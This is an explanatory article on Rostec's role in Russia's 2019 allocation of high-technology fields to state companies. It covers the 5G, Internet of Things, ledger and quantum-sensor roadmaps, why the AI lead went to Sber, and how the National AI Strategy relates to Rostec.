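# Rostec's role in Russia's national AI strategy and high-tech roadmaps

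## How Russia divided advanced technologies among state companies in 2019

Rostec is a Russian state corporation that holds most of the country's defence industry and many civilian manufacturers. State corporations are a distinct legal form, each created by its own federal law, and President Vladimir Putin signed Rostec's in November 2007. The president appoints the supervisory board and the general director. Sergey Chemezov has been general director from the beginning. The group has about 800 enterprises. At the end of 2023 it employed more than 660,000 people, and its revenue that year was 2.9 trillion rubles, or about $32 billion. Its military holdings include the rifle maker Kalashnikov, Russian Helicopters and the United Aircraft Corporation, whose plants build the MiG and Sukhoi fighters. On the civilian side, it has stakes in the carmaker Avtovaz, the truck maker Kamaz and the titanium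 producer VSMPO-Avisma. Chemezov said civilian products made up 45% of production in 2022.

The programme that brought Rostec into national technology planning began with decrees Putin issued in May 2018. The decrees set goals for 2024, which the government turned into "national projects", or packages of spending and infrastructure plans. One of these was Digital Economy, a trillion-ruble programme according to the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2020). Part of it supported seven "end-to-end" digital technologies, meaning technologies that serve many industries. *Russia's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, an *Orbis* article by Petrella, Miller and Cooper (2020), lists them as artificial intelligence, wireless communications (5G), robotics, virtual reality, blockchain, quantum computing and new production technologies.

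In 2019 the government began to assign advanced technologies to state companies. It gave AI to Sber, the country's largest bank, which is state-owned and was called Sberbank until 2020. Rostec's fields included 5G equipment, the Internet of Things, quantum sensors and distributed ledgers (databases, such as blockchains, that many parties maintain together). The government made these assignments through two separate processes within half a year, which accounts of the period tend to merge.

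### Tenders in the spring, agreements in July

In early 2019 the government held a competition to draft roadmaps, which were plans for developing and financing each technology. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, announced results around the start of April, according to a news report cited by Petrella and colleagues. Sber was to draft the AI roadmap, Rostec the one on 5G and Rosatom the one on quantum computing. Although the task was formally only to draft a plan, in practice the drafter had considerable influence over which projects it included and who would pay for them, as the AI roadmap later showed. Rostec's subsidiaries applied for 5G, blockchain, quantum technologies, robotics components, the industrial internet and big data. The last two are not among the seven technologies in the national project, so the list of tenders cannot have matched the project's list exactly.

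The July agreements grew out of a proposal Putin made at the St Petersburg economic forum on 7 June 2019. He proposed that large companies become the state's leading partners in developing particular fields, and told the government to organise it. The examples in TASS's *Putin proposes business-state partnership in technology development* were AI, new materials, genome technologies, portable energy sources, and ways to transmit and store energy. The proposal covered leading private companies as well as state ones.

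Rostec's agreement on the Internet of Things stems from government order 1484-r of 8 July 2019, according to *Развитие отдельных высокотехнологичных направлений* (Абакумов, Авербах et al., 2022), a white book on selected high-technology areas that Moscow's Higher School of Economics prepared with the Economy Ministry and the companies themselves. Two days later the companies and the government exchanged the signed documents in front of Putin. The state controls every lead company listed in the white book, so the invitation to private firms had no visible effect at this level.

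Interfax's *Putin pledges state support for firms focused on high tech* (2019) calls these documents "letters of intent", and the description fits. According to the state news agency TASS, Putin said at the ceremony that he expected the companies to provide leadership in technology, personnel and finance, arguing that the corporate sector provides up to 80% of successful research and development worldwide. The state promised financial and tax instruments and a comfortable regulatory environment, including "flexible experimental legal solutions". The American intelligence firm Stratfor noted the same day that the contracts contained no budgets and that observers expected figures closer to the autumn, in a text reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Stratfor* (2019).

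A roadmap for each field was to provide the detail. Putin said the roadmaps would set targets for sales, infrastructure and output based on domestic technologies. More broadly, according to the white book, each roadmap should cover a single cycle that starts with creating favourable legal rules, then moves to developing the key technologies, using them in industry and promoting them abroad. Deputy prime ministers and the relevant ministries oversee the work, and the first deputy prime minister and the Economy Ministry coordinate it.

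The agreements were therefore closer to mandates than to contracts, since each named the company responsible for a field and left money and targets to a later document. The government could also withdraw them, as it did in December 2021 with its agreement with Roscosmos on space systems. Other agreements were renewed or extended. Nuclear Engineering International gives 2024 as the horizon of Rosatom's quantum computing project, but in January 2023 the government and Rosatom signed an agreement on new materials that runs to 2030 and provides for almost a hundred new products, according to TASS. Russian Railways worked with the finance and economy ministries in 2022 to extend its quantum communications roadmap to 2030, according to Embassy Life.

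Much of the confusion between the two processes arises because both use the word "roadmap". The July agreements are the relevant ones for Rostec. Абакумов and colleagues call the Internet of Things roadmap, which a government commission approved in December 2020, the main mechanism for carrying out the agreement. Rostec's *Russian Government Approves Roadmap for 5G Development* (2020) also presents the 5G roadmap as a product of the July 2019 agreement. Both roadmaps were approved more than sixteen months after the ceremony.

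### Who received what

The nearest thing to an official list is a table in the white book, which names 16 high-technology areas with the lead company and the responsible ministry for each. It shows the position in 2022, with additions made since the first round. The entries for the five companies that matter most here are these:

| Company | Areas it leads alone | Areas it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sber | None | Artificial intelligence, with the Russian Direct Investment Fund |
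| Rostec | Internet of Things; distributed ledgers; quantum sensors; microelectronics and electronic components | 5G, with Rostelecom; new production technologies, with Rosatom |
| Rosatom | Quantum computing; new materials and substances; energy storage (agreement still unsigned in 2022) | New production technologies, with Rostec |
| Russian Railways | Quantum communications | None |
| Rostelecom, the state telecoms company | New internet communication technologies | 5G, with Rostec |

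The remaining areas went to the grid company Rosseti (power transmission and smart grids), the oil company Rosneft (genetics), Gazprom (hydrogen) and Roscosmos.

Rostec has six entries, more than any other company. Secondary sources give shorter, conflicting lists. Stratfor's note lists quantum sensors and a share of 5G for Rostec. The trade site Inside Quantum Technology reprinted that list a few weeks later in *Russia Signs Agreements with Russian Entities to Develop Quantum Technologies* (2019). Petrella and colleagues name 5G, distributed ledgers and the industrial Internet of Things, but not quantum sensors.

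Everything on both lists appears in the official table, but each list is incomplete in a different way. The division of responsibility between ministries may explain why. The three fields that Petrella and colleagues name all fall under the Ministry of Digital Development, which shares responsibility for 5G with the Industry and Trade Ministry. The Industry and Trade Ministry alone is responsible for quantum sensors and microelectronics, so they could easily be left out of an article about the Digital Economy project.

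The six statements of intent were not all signed in July 2019. The one on new production technologies came later. World Nuclear News' *Rosatom extends digital technology progress* reports that the government, Rosatom and Rostec signed it at a meeting under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko, who did not take office until January 2020. There is good evidence that the statements on 5G, the Internet of Things and quantum sensors were signed in July. The one on distributed ledgers probably was too, since the white book places ledgers, like most of the areas it studies, in the first wave of 2019. The table gives no signing dates, so the date for microelectronics remains unclear.

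For AI, the white book cites two orders, dated 8 July and 3 September 2019, for the agreements with Sber and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state investor that often takes on projects of interest to the Kremlin. Sber was at the July ceremony, so the fund presumably joined in September.

### Why AI went to Sber

Russia's choice of a bank to lead its work on AI is odd, especially since the alternatives included the conglomerate Rostec, which makes guided weapons, and a successful internet company. Petrella and colleagues offer the fullest explanation, though it is partly conjecture.

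Sber set up an in-house software company, SberTech, in 2011, started a venture fund for financial technology, big data and AI in 2016, and opened what was then Russia's largest data centre in 2017. SberTech grew to 11,500 employees, and the number of "big data initiatives" at the bank rose from ten in 2016 to 575. (The last two figures come from Sber's own strategy document, and "initiative" is a loose term.) Sber's chief executive, German Gref, is a former economy minister and a confidant of Putin, and many Russians credit his spending on technology with turning a sluggish Soviet-era bank into an efficient one. Petrella and colleagues infer that the Kremlin hoped other state bodies would copy Sber, which is plausible, though they cite no official who said so.

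Rostec's subsidiaries applied for six roadmaps in the spring tenders, but none applied for the AI roadmap. Yandex, the private company behind Russia's main search engine and the Alice voice assistant, did not apply for any. Petrella and colleagues think Rostec put other technologies first and "ceded leadership" to Sber, while Yandex's relations with the Kremlin shut it out.

The evidence that the Russian state distrusted Yandex is reasonably solid, but it does not show why the company stayed out of a tender in the spring. Putin had hinted that Americans on Yandex's board were agents of foreign influence, and a 2019 bill would have capped foreign ownership of important internet companies at 20%. The bill was dropped after Yandex agreed, in November 2019, to a new foundation with two board seats and the power to block sales of more than a tenth of Yandex's shares. Yandex may have stayed out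 of the tender because it expected to lose, or because it did not want to write government plans. The same expectation of losing could also have kept Rostec's subsidiaries away, since Sber was an obvious favourite.

Rostec did have an interest in AI by then. One of its subsidiaries had bought 12.5% of the facial recognition company NtechLab in 2018. Its public statements gave AI less attention, which partly supports Petrella and colleagues' reading. In a press release two weeks after the July ceremony, Rostec (2019) listed distributed ledgers, big data, the Internet of Things and 5G as basic technologies of the digital economy, but not AI. However, AI already belonged to Sber by that date, and companies tend to advertise the fields they have been given, so the release would look much the same whether Rostec had declined AI or had never had a chance at it.

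Petrella and colleagues suggest that some technology-minded officials in the Kremlin may have preferred Sber because it would keep AI investment from becoming a domain of the security services and the military. This is the weakest part of their argument, since they name no official and cite no document. It is broadly consistent, however, with a report by OSW, the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, which describes fierce rivalry over digital policy and public money, with the Defence Ministry and the state companies as the strongest lobbyists.

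The idea that someone in the Kremlin wanted to keep AI away from the military fits less well with what the military was doing. The Defence Ministry had proposed its own ten-point plan for AI in March 2018, a year before the tenders, and Ifri (2020), the French Institute of International Relations, finds that the authorities also handed large parts of AI development to the armed forces and the defence industry. If anyone did want this, they can at most have put the civilian programme under civilian management.

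Gaaze (2019), in the August opinion piece *How the Kremlin Set Its Sights on Artificial Intelligence*, gives a less flattering account, in which Gref shared an interest with Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official in charge of domestic politics. Gaaze argues that Sber wanted to earn more from its customers, the Kremlin wanted to know more about voters, and both needed large collections of personal data. As evidence, Gaaze cites a plan for Sber and the city of Moscow to experiment with anonymised records of payments, fines and health checks, under a council that included Gref, Kiriyenko and the mayor. The plan was real, according to the newspaper *Kommersant*. But it became public a month after the July agreements, and it is better evidence of what Sber and the Kremlin hoped to do with AI than of how Sber came to lead it.

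The best supported explanation is that Sber wanted the role, had the money, a large technology arm and the Kremlin's trust, and faced no rival bid from Rostec or Yandex. The arrangement has lasted. Interfax's *Putin receives detailed information about AI development in Russia, world at Sberbank* (2025) reports that when Putin visited Sber's headquarters in November 2025, the briefing on AI in Russia and abroad took an hour and a half.

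### What Sber's roadmap was to cost

Sber also stood to gain from writing the plan. The government approved its AI roadmap in October 2019, after several revisions, with an estimated cost of 392 billion rubles for 2020 to 2024. The largest share, 35.1%, was for decision-making systems, and computer vision came second with 21.6%. Four months later a new proposal brought the total down to 244 billion, about $3.8 billion at the exchange rate of the time. These are the figures that Petrella and colleagues give, in billions of rubles:

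| Source of money | October 2019 | February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal budget | 56.8 | 91 |
| Extra-budgetary funding | 334.9 | 152 |
| Total | 392 | 244 |

The entire reduction came from extra-budgetary funding, meaning money from companies and investors, which dropped by more than half while the federal share rose. The October plan had apparently counted on far more corporate money than companies were ready to provide. The 91 billion is almost identical to the 90.5 billion that the government first planned for the separate AI Federal Project. The two documents may describe some of the same money, so adding their totals could count it twice.

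Sber offered 112 billion of the 152 billion from outside the budget, or nearly three quarters. Almost 55 billion of that was for AI applications in Sber's own business, so more than a fifth of the national plan was Sber's spending on itself. Petrella and colleagues point out that the bank would probably have spent much of this money anyway. Another 34 billion would go into developing AI software, 13 billion into research and 4.5 billion into better data for machine learning.

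The pandemic then put even the smaller plan in doubt. In September 2020, officials proposed taking 92 billion rubles from the Digital Economy national project for 2021 to 2023. Some of that money was to come from the Digital Technologies federal project, which contained the AI roadmap and two months later became the source of Rostec's subsidy for 5G equipment.

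## What Rostec planned and delivered in its own technology areas

The 5G subsidy is the clearest case of federal money attached to one of Rostec's July 2019 agreements. The other areas are less well documented. A government commission approved three of the four roadmaps below in late 2020, but there is no sign that it ever approved the one for quantum sensors. These are the known figures:

| Area | Roadmap approved | Money planned to 2024 | Main targets for 2024 | Known results |
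|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G | 16 November 2020 | 208 billion rubles: about 29 billion federal, about 179 billion extra-budgetary | 10,000 base stations, 5 million subscribers, networks in ten large cities, 30% Russian equipment | Targets missed; ministry now proposes launch in large cities by the end of 2027 |
| Internet of Things | 8 December 2020 | 41.6 billion rubles proposed by Rostec; extra-budgetary share unclear | Sales by Russian companies of 230.9 billion rubles, up from 44.4 billion in 2020 | Individual products in use; total sales unclear |
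| Distributed ledgers | 8 December 2020 | No figure known | General goals, no known numbers | Projects by several public bodies; nothing to measure them against |
| Quantum sensors | No approval known; still a draft in May 2021 | No separate figure known | None known | Rosatom entered the field in 2026 |

### 5G and the dispute over Russian equipment

5G is the fifth generation of mobile networks, with speeds of at least 10 gigabits per second and delays of no more than a millisecond. It needs base stations, which exchange radio signals with phones and other devices, and a core network, which routes the traffic. Under the roadmap, Rostec was responsible for developing the equipment, and Rostelecom for building the networks and the services that run on them.

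In November 2018, Rostelecom and the mobile operator MegaFon were in talks with Rostec about a consortium that would use domestic equipment to make 5G cheaper, according to RCR Wireless (2019). In July 2019, Rostec announced that its enterprises had started work on 5G equipment that would follow international standards and be compatible with other manufacturers' devices. At that stage it also invited foreign manufacturers, "such as from India and China", to become partners.

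By the time of the roadmap, the main argument was independence. Абакумов and colleagues, whose white book draws on material from Rostec, argue that mobile networks are critical infrastructure, so Russia should develop and make the equipment itself. Five manufacturers (Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung) hold 95% of the world market. Most of the leading companies' patents cover parts of the 5G standard, so a new manufacturer has to buy licences from its competitors. A domestic 5G industry would also create demand for microelectronics, another of Rostec's areas, because telecoms equipment uses more than 35% of the world's electronic components. Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko similarly said in ICT.Moscow's *The Cabinet of Ministers of Russia approved the roadmap for the development* (2020) that import substitution would speed up Russian industry, and he called matching foreign quality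 ambitious but realistic.

A draft of the 5G roadmap would have required operators to install Russian-made servers, according to The Moscow Times' *5G Network Must Use Russian Equipment* (2019). The news outlet RBC, which had seen the draft, pointed out that the technology did not yet exist in Russia, and an industry expert it quoted raised concerns about the cost. Абакумов and colleagues concede the technology gap, putting Russia three to five years behind the leaders in basic 5G technology. They also say it has too little capacity to make the necessary components and accounts for 0.1% of the world's 5G patent applications.

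The roadmap the commission approved was less demanding than the draft. Russian equipment was to make up 30% of commercial networks by 2024, and at least ten cities of more than a million people were to have 5G networks that used some of this equipment. The plan also called for 20 projects in key industries and for 50 million subscribers by 2030. ICT.Moscow's *$2.6 billion will be allocated for the development of 5G in Russia* (2020) put the total cost to 2024 at 208 billion rubles. Of this, 21.5 billion was Rostec's subsidy for developing the equipment and starting serial production, and 7.4 billion was for clearing radio frequencies, according to Rostec. Companies were to provide the remaining 86% or so.

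The budget pressure of 2020 did not reduce the subsidy. In July 2021 Rostec and the digital ministry signed an agreement that provided the same amount and required Rostec to arrange co-financing, according to PLUSworld (2021). But the subsidy was small for the task, at about $280 million over four years. The five leading manufacturers spent more than $30 billion on research and development in 2020 alone, about four fifths of it on mobile network equipment. Rostec tried to spread the work by forming a consortium, and ten Russian manufacturers had agreed to join, according to bne IntelliNews' *Rostec to be in charge of Russia's 5G scheme*.

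Operators had little reason to supply the rest of the money, largely because of a separate dispute over frequencies. They wanted the 3.4–3.8 GHz band, which many other countries use for 5G. In Russia it carries military satellite communications, and the government would not vacate it. The alternative, 4.8–4.99 GHz, requires more base stations and more electricity. Earlier estimates had put the cost of 5G to 2024 at 55 billion rubles if operators built one network together and 161 billion if each built its own. The Russian credit rating agency AKRA expected the cost to reach around a trillion rubles by 2027 if they had to use the higher band. This was also a problem for Rostec, because operators would not need 5G base stations unless they built the networks.

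Rostec developed base stations, but the documented ones are for 4G. Its subsidiary Spektr, founded in 2021, designed four models, and the operators VTK Mobile and Beeline tested them, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Russian telcos test domestic 4G base stations*. The military-linked operator Voentelecom planned to use Rostec's stations in Russian-occupied Crimea. The only production figure comes from a source close to the government, who said that Spektr had managed to buy components for 60 stations.

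That figure complicates the case for independence. Ericsson and Nokia left Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which supports the warning about relying on a few foreign suppliers. But a Russian station built from imported chips still depends on foreign suppliers, at an earlier stage of production. The source did not say where Spektr's components came from, but a company that struggles to find parts for 60 stations is far from able to supply a national network.

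The larger orders went to other Russian manufacturers:

- **Irteya** had the first 5G stations in the Industry and Trade Ministry's register of Russian products, in January 2025. The first batch was already in the network of the operator MTS, and the company planned to raise output to 15,000 a year, according to www1.ru's *First Russian-made 5G base stations included in the Ministry of Industry and* (2025). Beeline was due to receive 2,000 Irteya stations in 2026, www1.ru reported that November.
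- **Bulat** had supplied more than 4,000 stations to the operator T2 by early 2026, according to www1.ru's *T2 Operator Sets Record for Base Station Construction in Russia in 2025* (2026). These are 2G and 4G stations. Bulat is a subsidiary of Rostelecom, as Interfax's *Bulat to start producing 2G/4G base stations in April* notes, so the company responsible for networks has a better documented record in equipment than Rostec.

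Spektr is still among Russia's base-station makers. In July 2025 the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that manufacturers would ship the first thousand "4G and 5G ready" stations by the end of the year, for installation from 2026. www1.ru's *The first domestic base stations for 4G and 5G networks will begin* (2025) lists Spektr as one of the four Russian makers, with Irteya, Bulat and Yadro, but does not give each company's share of the thousand.

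The 5G networks have yet to be built. The ministry planned to auction frequencies in the higher band in 2025, but cancelled the auction after operators objected to the terms. The operators estimated that networks in that band would take 20 to 30 years to pay for themselves. In August 2026 the ministry proposed letting them launch 5G on their existing 4G frequencies, using foreign equipment already installed by 1 September, according to Interfax's *Telecoms operators from Russia's 'big four' will be able to use 'old'* (2026). Under the proposal, cities of more than a million people would have 5G by the end of 2027, and operators would switch gradually to Russian base stations between 2027 and 2031. Operators would thus build the networks first and fit Russian equipment later, reversing the order in the 2019 draft.

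### The Internet of Things

The Internet of Things consists of networked devices that collect and exchange data and that people can control remotely, such as smart electricity meters. The industrial version links sensors on factory equipment. Rostec's mandate covers both. The technology was already mature when the commission approved the roadmap, so the difficulty was mainly commercial. According to Абакумов and colleagues, foreign products had saturated the Russian market, and most Russian companies in the field earned their money by installing them.

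The roadmap aims to remove legal barriers, help create commercially successful Russian platforms and services, and make Russian data protocols and software work together. Rostec set up a competence centre, as the agreement required. The government chose priority uses that were mostly public services or safety systems, including utility metering, fire safety, monitoring industrial emissions and tracking valuable timber.

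The financial target was far more ambitious. In March 2021, three months after the roadmap's approval, Rostec proposed investing 41.6 billion rubles by 2024. It predicted that Russian companies' sales would rise from 44.4 billion rubles in 2020 to 230.9 billion in 2024, according to ICT.Moscow's *Rostec proposed to invest $544 million in the development of domestic technologies* (2021). That is growth of about 51% a year, whereas the market research company IDC expected worldwide spending to grow by 11.3%. Much of the increase would presumably have come from regulation, since the government was planning to require companies to use only Russian devices to collect data in housing, fire safety and environmental monitoring.

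Rostec also had a commercial interest in the rules. It co-owned GLONASS-TM, which planned a national network of more than 34,000 base stations for connected devices, costing 53 billion rubles over 2020–2024, according to East-West Digital News' *Russian billionaire, defense conglomerate and satellite navigation operator team up to create*. The network was to use XNB, a protocol from a company owned by the businessman Igor Rotenberg. Rostec was responsible for making competing Russian protocols compatible while co-owning a company that planned to use one of them. Sber was in a similar position in AI, where it wrote a national plan that included its own projects.

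It is unclear whether sales came near the target, but Rostec does have products in use. One is IoMT.Istok, the core of a system for monitoring patients' health remotely, which comes from Rostec's electronics holding Ruselectronics. In March 2025 Rostec announced that the digital ministry had added IoMT.Istok to the register of Russian software, which allows its use across the country. Several regions, including Moscow region, Bashkortostan and Yakutia, were already introducing the system under an experimental legal regime. The product fits the government's plan, which includes remote monitoring among its health care targets, but it is little evidence of how the wider market is doing.

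This area also has the most direct link to AI. Абакумов and colleagues treat AI, 5G and the Internet of Things as technologies that should develop together, with devices collecting the data, mobile networks carrying it and machine learning analysing it. In transport, for example, the government plans AI traffic models that use data from connected devices. AI also needs modern electronic components, and driverless vehicles need 5G. Rostec's role is to supply the data, connections and hardware that other companies' AI would use.

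### Distributed ledgers

Participants in a distributed ledger follow a common procedure for accepting or rejecting new entries, which makes it hard for any one of them to alter the records unnoticed. The goal of Rostec's roadmap is a set of Russian ledger technologies, partly open-source, that can exchange data with each other and with connected devices. The roadmap also includes a national hosting service on which small companies and individuals could build applications.

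The practical reason for the open-source approach was that many Russian systems ran on foreign platforms such as Hyperledger and Ethereum. Anyone can inspect and copy their code, so relying on them is less serious than relying on foreign base stations or chips. Russia also had less to invent. Абакумов and colleagues judge the technology ready enough that state support should consist mainly of adapting the law.

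These public projects came largely from their future users. The Federal Tax Service ran a ledger for interest-free loans to small and medium-sized businesses, which more than 4,200 organisations had joined. The state housing bank DOM.RF issued an electronic mortgage certificate to replace a paper one, and the Central Election Commission ordered a voting service. Innopolis University received a state grant to develop a blockchain platform in 2019, more than a year before the roadmap existed. These projects suggest that ledgers were spreading in Russia, but they are weak evidence of Rostec's leadership because much of this work would probably have happened without the agreement.

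### Quantum sensors

Quantum sensors use quantum effects to measure time, gravity, magnetic fields and other quantities very precisely. Some could guide a vehicle without satellite signals, and others could help to find oil or diagnose disease. The 2019 roadmap for quantum technologies, which was not Rostec's own, covered sensors, computing and communications. It lists atomic clocks, gravity meters based on rubidium atoms, and magnetic sensors made from diamond among the promising Russian projects. It rates Russian quantum sensors at levels 1 to 5 on the nine-point scale of technological readiness, compared with 3 to 9 worldwide. The programme for all three fields was to cost 51.1 billion rubles, including 8.7 billion of extra-budgetary funding.

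The government then divided quantum technologies between three companies, and Rostec fell behind the other two. The commission approved Rosatom's roadmap for quantum computing in July 2020 and Russian Railways' for quantum communications in August. In May 2021 the presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences noted that Rostec's roadmap was still under consideration. It told its council on quantum technologies to prepare proposals for reworking the roadmap with three ministries by 15 October.

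The state of the science does not easily explain the delay. The same resolution describes Russian results in quantum sensing as close to practical use and reports that Russian superconducting detectors, which register single particles of light, have a significant share of the world market. One possible reason for the delay is that sensors vary much more than computing or communications technologies. The 2019 roadmap recommended setting priorities product by product, which makes a single plan harder to write. It also named universities and research institutes as the main Russian developers, so Rostec would have had to organise work done mostly outside its own enterprises.

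In December 2025, the physicist Alexander Sergeev, scientific director of the National Centre for Physics and Mathematics, said Russian research centres planned to develop more than six quantum-sensor systems by 2031, according to www1.ru's *Russian scientists plan to develop six quantum sensor systems by 2031* (2025).

### New production technologies and the renewal after 2022

The statement of intent on new production technologies, the area that Rostec shares with Rosatom, covers new materials, methods and processes that industry has so far adopted only to a limited extent. It was signed at a meeting in the closed nuclear city of Sarov, probably between August and November 2020, because World Nuclear News describes the quantum computing roadmap of 31 July 2020 as already approved and gives a deadline of 30 November for the new roadmap.

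Rosatom appears to have led the work. The government agreed to Rosatom's schedule for the roadmap, and Rosatom sent its general director and its head of digitalisation to the meeting. It also had relevant products, such as software for modelling the construction of nuclear plants in detail. Rostec, whose factories were an obvious place to use the technologies, may still have contributed substantially.

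When the government began to renew its agreements and roadmaps in 2022, Rosatom was again prominent. AK&M's *The length of quantum networks in the Russian Federation by 2025 should* (2022) reports that the commission revised two roadmaps that November, Rosatom's for quantum computing and Russian Railways' for quantum communications. Rosatom's agreement on new materials followed in January 2023. Unlike the 2019 agreements, it had a stated cost. TASS quotes Denis Manturov, the industry minister, as putting it at more than 500 billion rubles to 2030, with a fifth from the state. The government was also to sign similar agreements with two universities, and more than 90 companies, institutes and associations had expressed interest in taking part. The work therefore depended less on one lead company, although most of the money was still to come from outside the budget.

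It is harder to establish which of its areas Rostec formally kept. In mobile networks, the government may have widened the 5G plan to include 4G. According to Skoltech (2023), the Moscow technology institute built a prototype 4G base station in April 2023 under a roadmap called "Current and Future Mobile Networks", which the digital ministry supervised. The roadmap's name suggests a wider plan, and including 4G would match what Russian manufacturers could produce, but the roadmap could also be a separate document.

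Rosatom has moved into quantum sensors, Rostec's area. Rosatom's chief executive, Alexey Likhachev, told TASS in 2025 that its scientific council was selecting projects to start in 2026, and AtomMedia's *Researchers Involved in Rosatom's Quantum Project Master Planar Technology to Scale Ion-Based* reports that the expansion went ahead that year. The government may have left both companies in the field, as it did with new production technologies, so Rostec has not necessarily lost its mandate.

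## The National AI Strategy and the place it leaves for Rostec

Rostec's areas include networks, connected devices and electronics that AI systems need, but AI has its own strategy. Putin approved the National AI Strategy by Decree 490 on 10 October 2019, three months after the government and Sber signed their agreement on AI. The strategy does not name Rostec, Sber or any other company, and it mentions state corporations only in general terms. It does set targets for microelectronics, one of the areas Rostec leads.

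### State corporations in Decree 490

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the decree into English as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The text does not identify the drafters. The Economy Ministry lists formulating the strategy among its completed tasks for 2019 in a notice that CSET translated as *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The ministry was therefore responsible for the strategy, though others may have written much of the text. Sber is the obvious candidate, since it was drafting the AI roadmap in the same year.

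The strategy defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions and, on specific tasks, achieve results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. The set consists of communications infrastructure, software, and procedures and services for handling data. This definition is broad enough that it arguably covers some of Rostec's work on networks.

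The aims are equally broad: a better quality of life, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy with a leading position in AI. The six objectives that follow from them cover research, software, data, hardware, skilled staff and regulation.

State corporations come up in three provisions:

- **Planning.** State corporations must use the strategy as the basis for their own planning documents where these concern AI.
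- **Implementation.** They share responsibility for carrying it out with ministries, regions, research institutes, private business and others.
- **Funding.** Their own money is one of the sources of finance, alongside the federal budget and private investment.

All three apply to Rostec in the same way as to every other state corporation, and none contains an amount, a deadline or a penalty. CSET criticised the whole strategy on similar grounds in October 2019, calling its measures of progress vague. CSET also expected the state and its companies to do most of the work, because private investment in Russian AI was limited.

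The strategy put a government commission on digital development in charge of coordination. It also called for an association of companies and scientific organisations, which would work with the government on an action plan, numerical targets and amendments every three years. Members of the association would therefore have a formal say in how the state measured progress.

In November 2019 the government also created an AI subcommittee, co-chaired by the economy minister and Gref. Its tasks included coordinating the AI Federal Project and helping carry out Sber's roadmap, so Gref helped oversee a plan Sber had written.

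The ministry's notice does not mention Rostec, although it covers the Internet of Things, one of Rostec's areas. That was the first of three fields for a "centre for the fourth industrial revolution", which the ministry planned to open on Sber's platform in 2020. Rostec had signed an agreement on the technology only months earlier. The centre was to provide expert support, which did not conflict with Rostec's mandate, but the ministry had turned to Sber for advice in a field where the government had already chosen Rostec.

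### Defence and hardware

The strategy includes national security among its aims but has no section on defence and sets no military targets. Its examples come from industry, health care, education and public services, and its provision on removing barriers to exports covers only civilian products. One of its principles forbids using AI to harm people or organisations intentionally. Taken literally, that would rule out most AI weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the Russian military's work at the time. CSET called the omission of defence significant because the defence establishment was working on robotics, unmanned systems, command and reconnaissance.

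The most likely explanation is that the strategy was a civilian document and military AI had its own plans, including the Defence Ministry's ten points of March 2018. If so, the strategy applies mainly to Rostec's civilian business.

The strategy's hardware goals come closest to giving Rostec a task. The state was to support the development of fast, energy-efficient Russian processors and the production of computing systems built mainly from domestic components. By 2024 Russia was to have microprocessors that matched foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency. By 2030 it was to have specialised data centres running on Russian chips, and to be selling those chips widely abroad.

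Rostec is the lead company for microelectronics and electronic components, on which these targets depended heavily. The strategy does not mention this link or assign the targets to any company. The targets were extremely ambitious for a country that, as the 5G roadmap showed, lacked the capacity to make components for its own base stations.

The problem remained on the official agenda in 2026. The tasks of a presidential AI commission formed that February included measures to develop computing capacity and "the necessary electronic component base", according to TASS's *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*. Sanctions had made the problem more urgent. *The Kremlin*, an article from the Indian foreign policy institute Gateway House, notes that Russia lost access to Nvidia's chips in 2022.

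### The 2024 revision

Putin revised the strategy with Decree 124 of 15 February 2024, more than four years after the original. The presidential administration was to draft the changes with the government and the AI Alliance, the association of AI companies that Gref announced in November 2019. TASS reported that the amendments ran to around 40 pages and quoted a passage on the "new challenges" that sanctions and other market changes had created in 2022 and 2023.

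DataGuidance's *Russia* lists definitions of datasets, AI models, large generative models and strong AI among the additions. But the 2019 text already defined datasets and described strong AI as a system that can solve varied problems and adapt to changing conditions as a person does. Large generative models were the more important addition, because by then Sber had GigaChat and Yandex had YandexGPT, both of which date from 2023, according to Gateway House. Rostec is not known for any comparable model.

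The revision probably also introduced the strategy's main economic target, which is for AI to add at least 11.2 trillion rubles to GDP in total by 2030. The 2019 version had no such figure. It called for a "significant increase" in scientific articles, registered inventions and practical applications, and left numerical targets to the action plan.

The revised strategy's GDP target applies to the whole economy. *Russia Updates National AI Strategy* (Werner, 2024) also reports a deadline of 1 July 2024 for including AI development in wider state plans, but that is a task for the government. None of these changes imposes a duty specifically on state corporations, so any requirement for Rostec to adopt AI, meet a target or report on its progress would have to come from other parts of the amendments or from separate instructions.

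### The money

The AI Federal Project was to give the strategy indicators and a budget. Decree 490 set 15 December 2019 as the deadline for approving the project, but approval came only in August 2020. By then the planned federal funding had shrunk from 90.5 billion rubles to 29.4 billion, and a budget proposal for 2021 to 2023 contained 16.5 billion.

Even the approved figure of 29.4 billion rubles may overstate the federal contribution. *National strategy*, a text that appears to come from Russia's national AI portal, lists 24.1 billion from the budget and 5.1 billion from other sources. Together these make 29.2 billion, so the approved figure may have included some corporate money. If so, the federal share was little more than a quarter of the original plan.

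These sums are small compared with what Rostec was due to receive in its own areas. Its subsidy for 5G equipment alone was 21.5 billion rubles, nearly as much as the federal budget for the entire AI project. Rostec therefore did not obviously lose federal money by leaving AI to Sber, but it did lose influence over a field that later became far more important to the government.

According to the Economy Ministry's notice, as translated by CSET, Sber's much larger roadmap was to include the results of the federal project as well as the work of Sber and the Russian Direct Investment Fund, so the two budgets overlap. It is unclear whether any of the money reached Rostec's companies.

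A new national project, Data Economy, replaced Digital Economy at the start of 2025 and has its own federal project on AI. It is likewise unclear whether Rostec has a task in it. When Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin met Chemezov in July 2026, he instead talked about the "national projects of technological leadership", another group launched in 2025. These are meant to build complete chains from basic research to serial production, which suits a manufacturer like Rostec much better than a programme centred on software and data.

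### What Rostec does with AI

Rostec can use AI without leading AI policy. Several of the industrial uses in the 2019 strategy would suit its factories, such as predicting equipment failures, planning supplies and automating repetitive work. AI could also help with quality control, particularly in engine production, where a system trained on images of parts could flag possible defects for an inspector. With about 800 enterprises, Rostec could become one of the country's largest industrial users of AI, but it is hard to judge how far it has moved in that direction.

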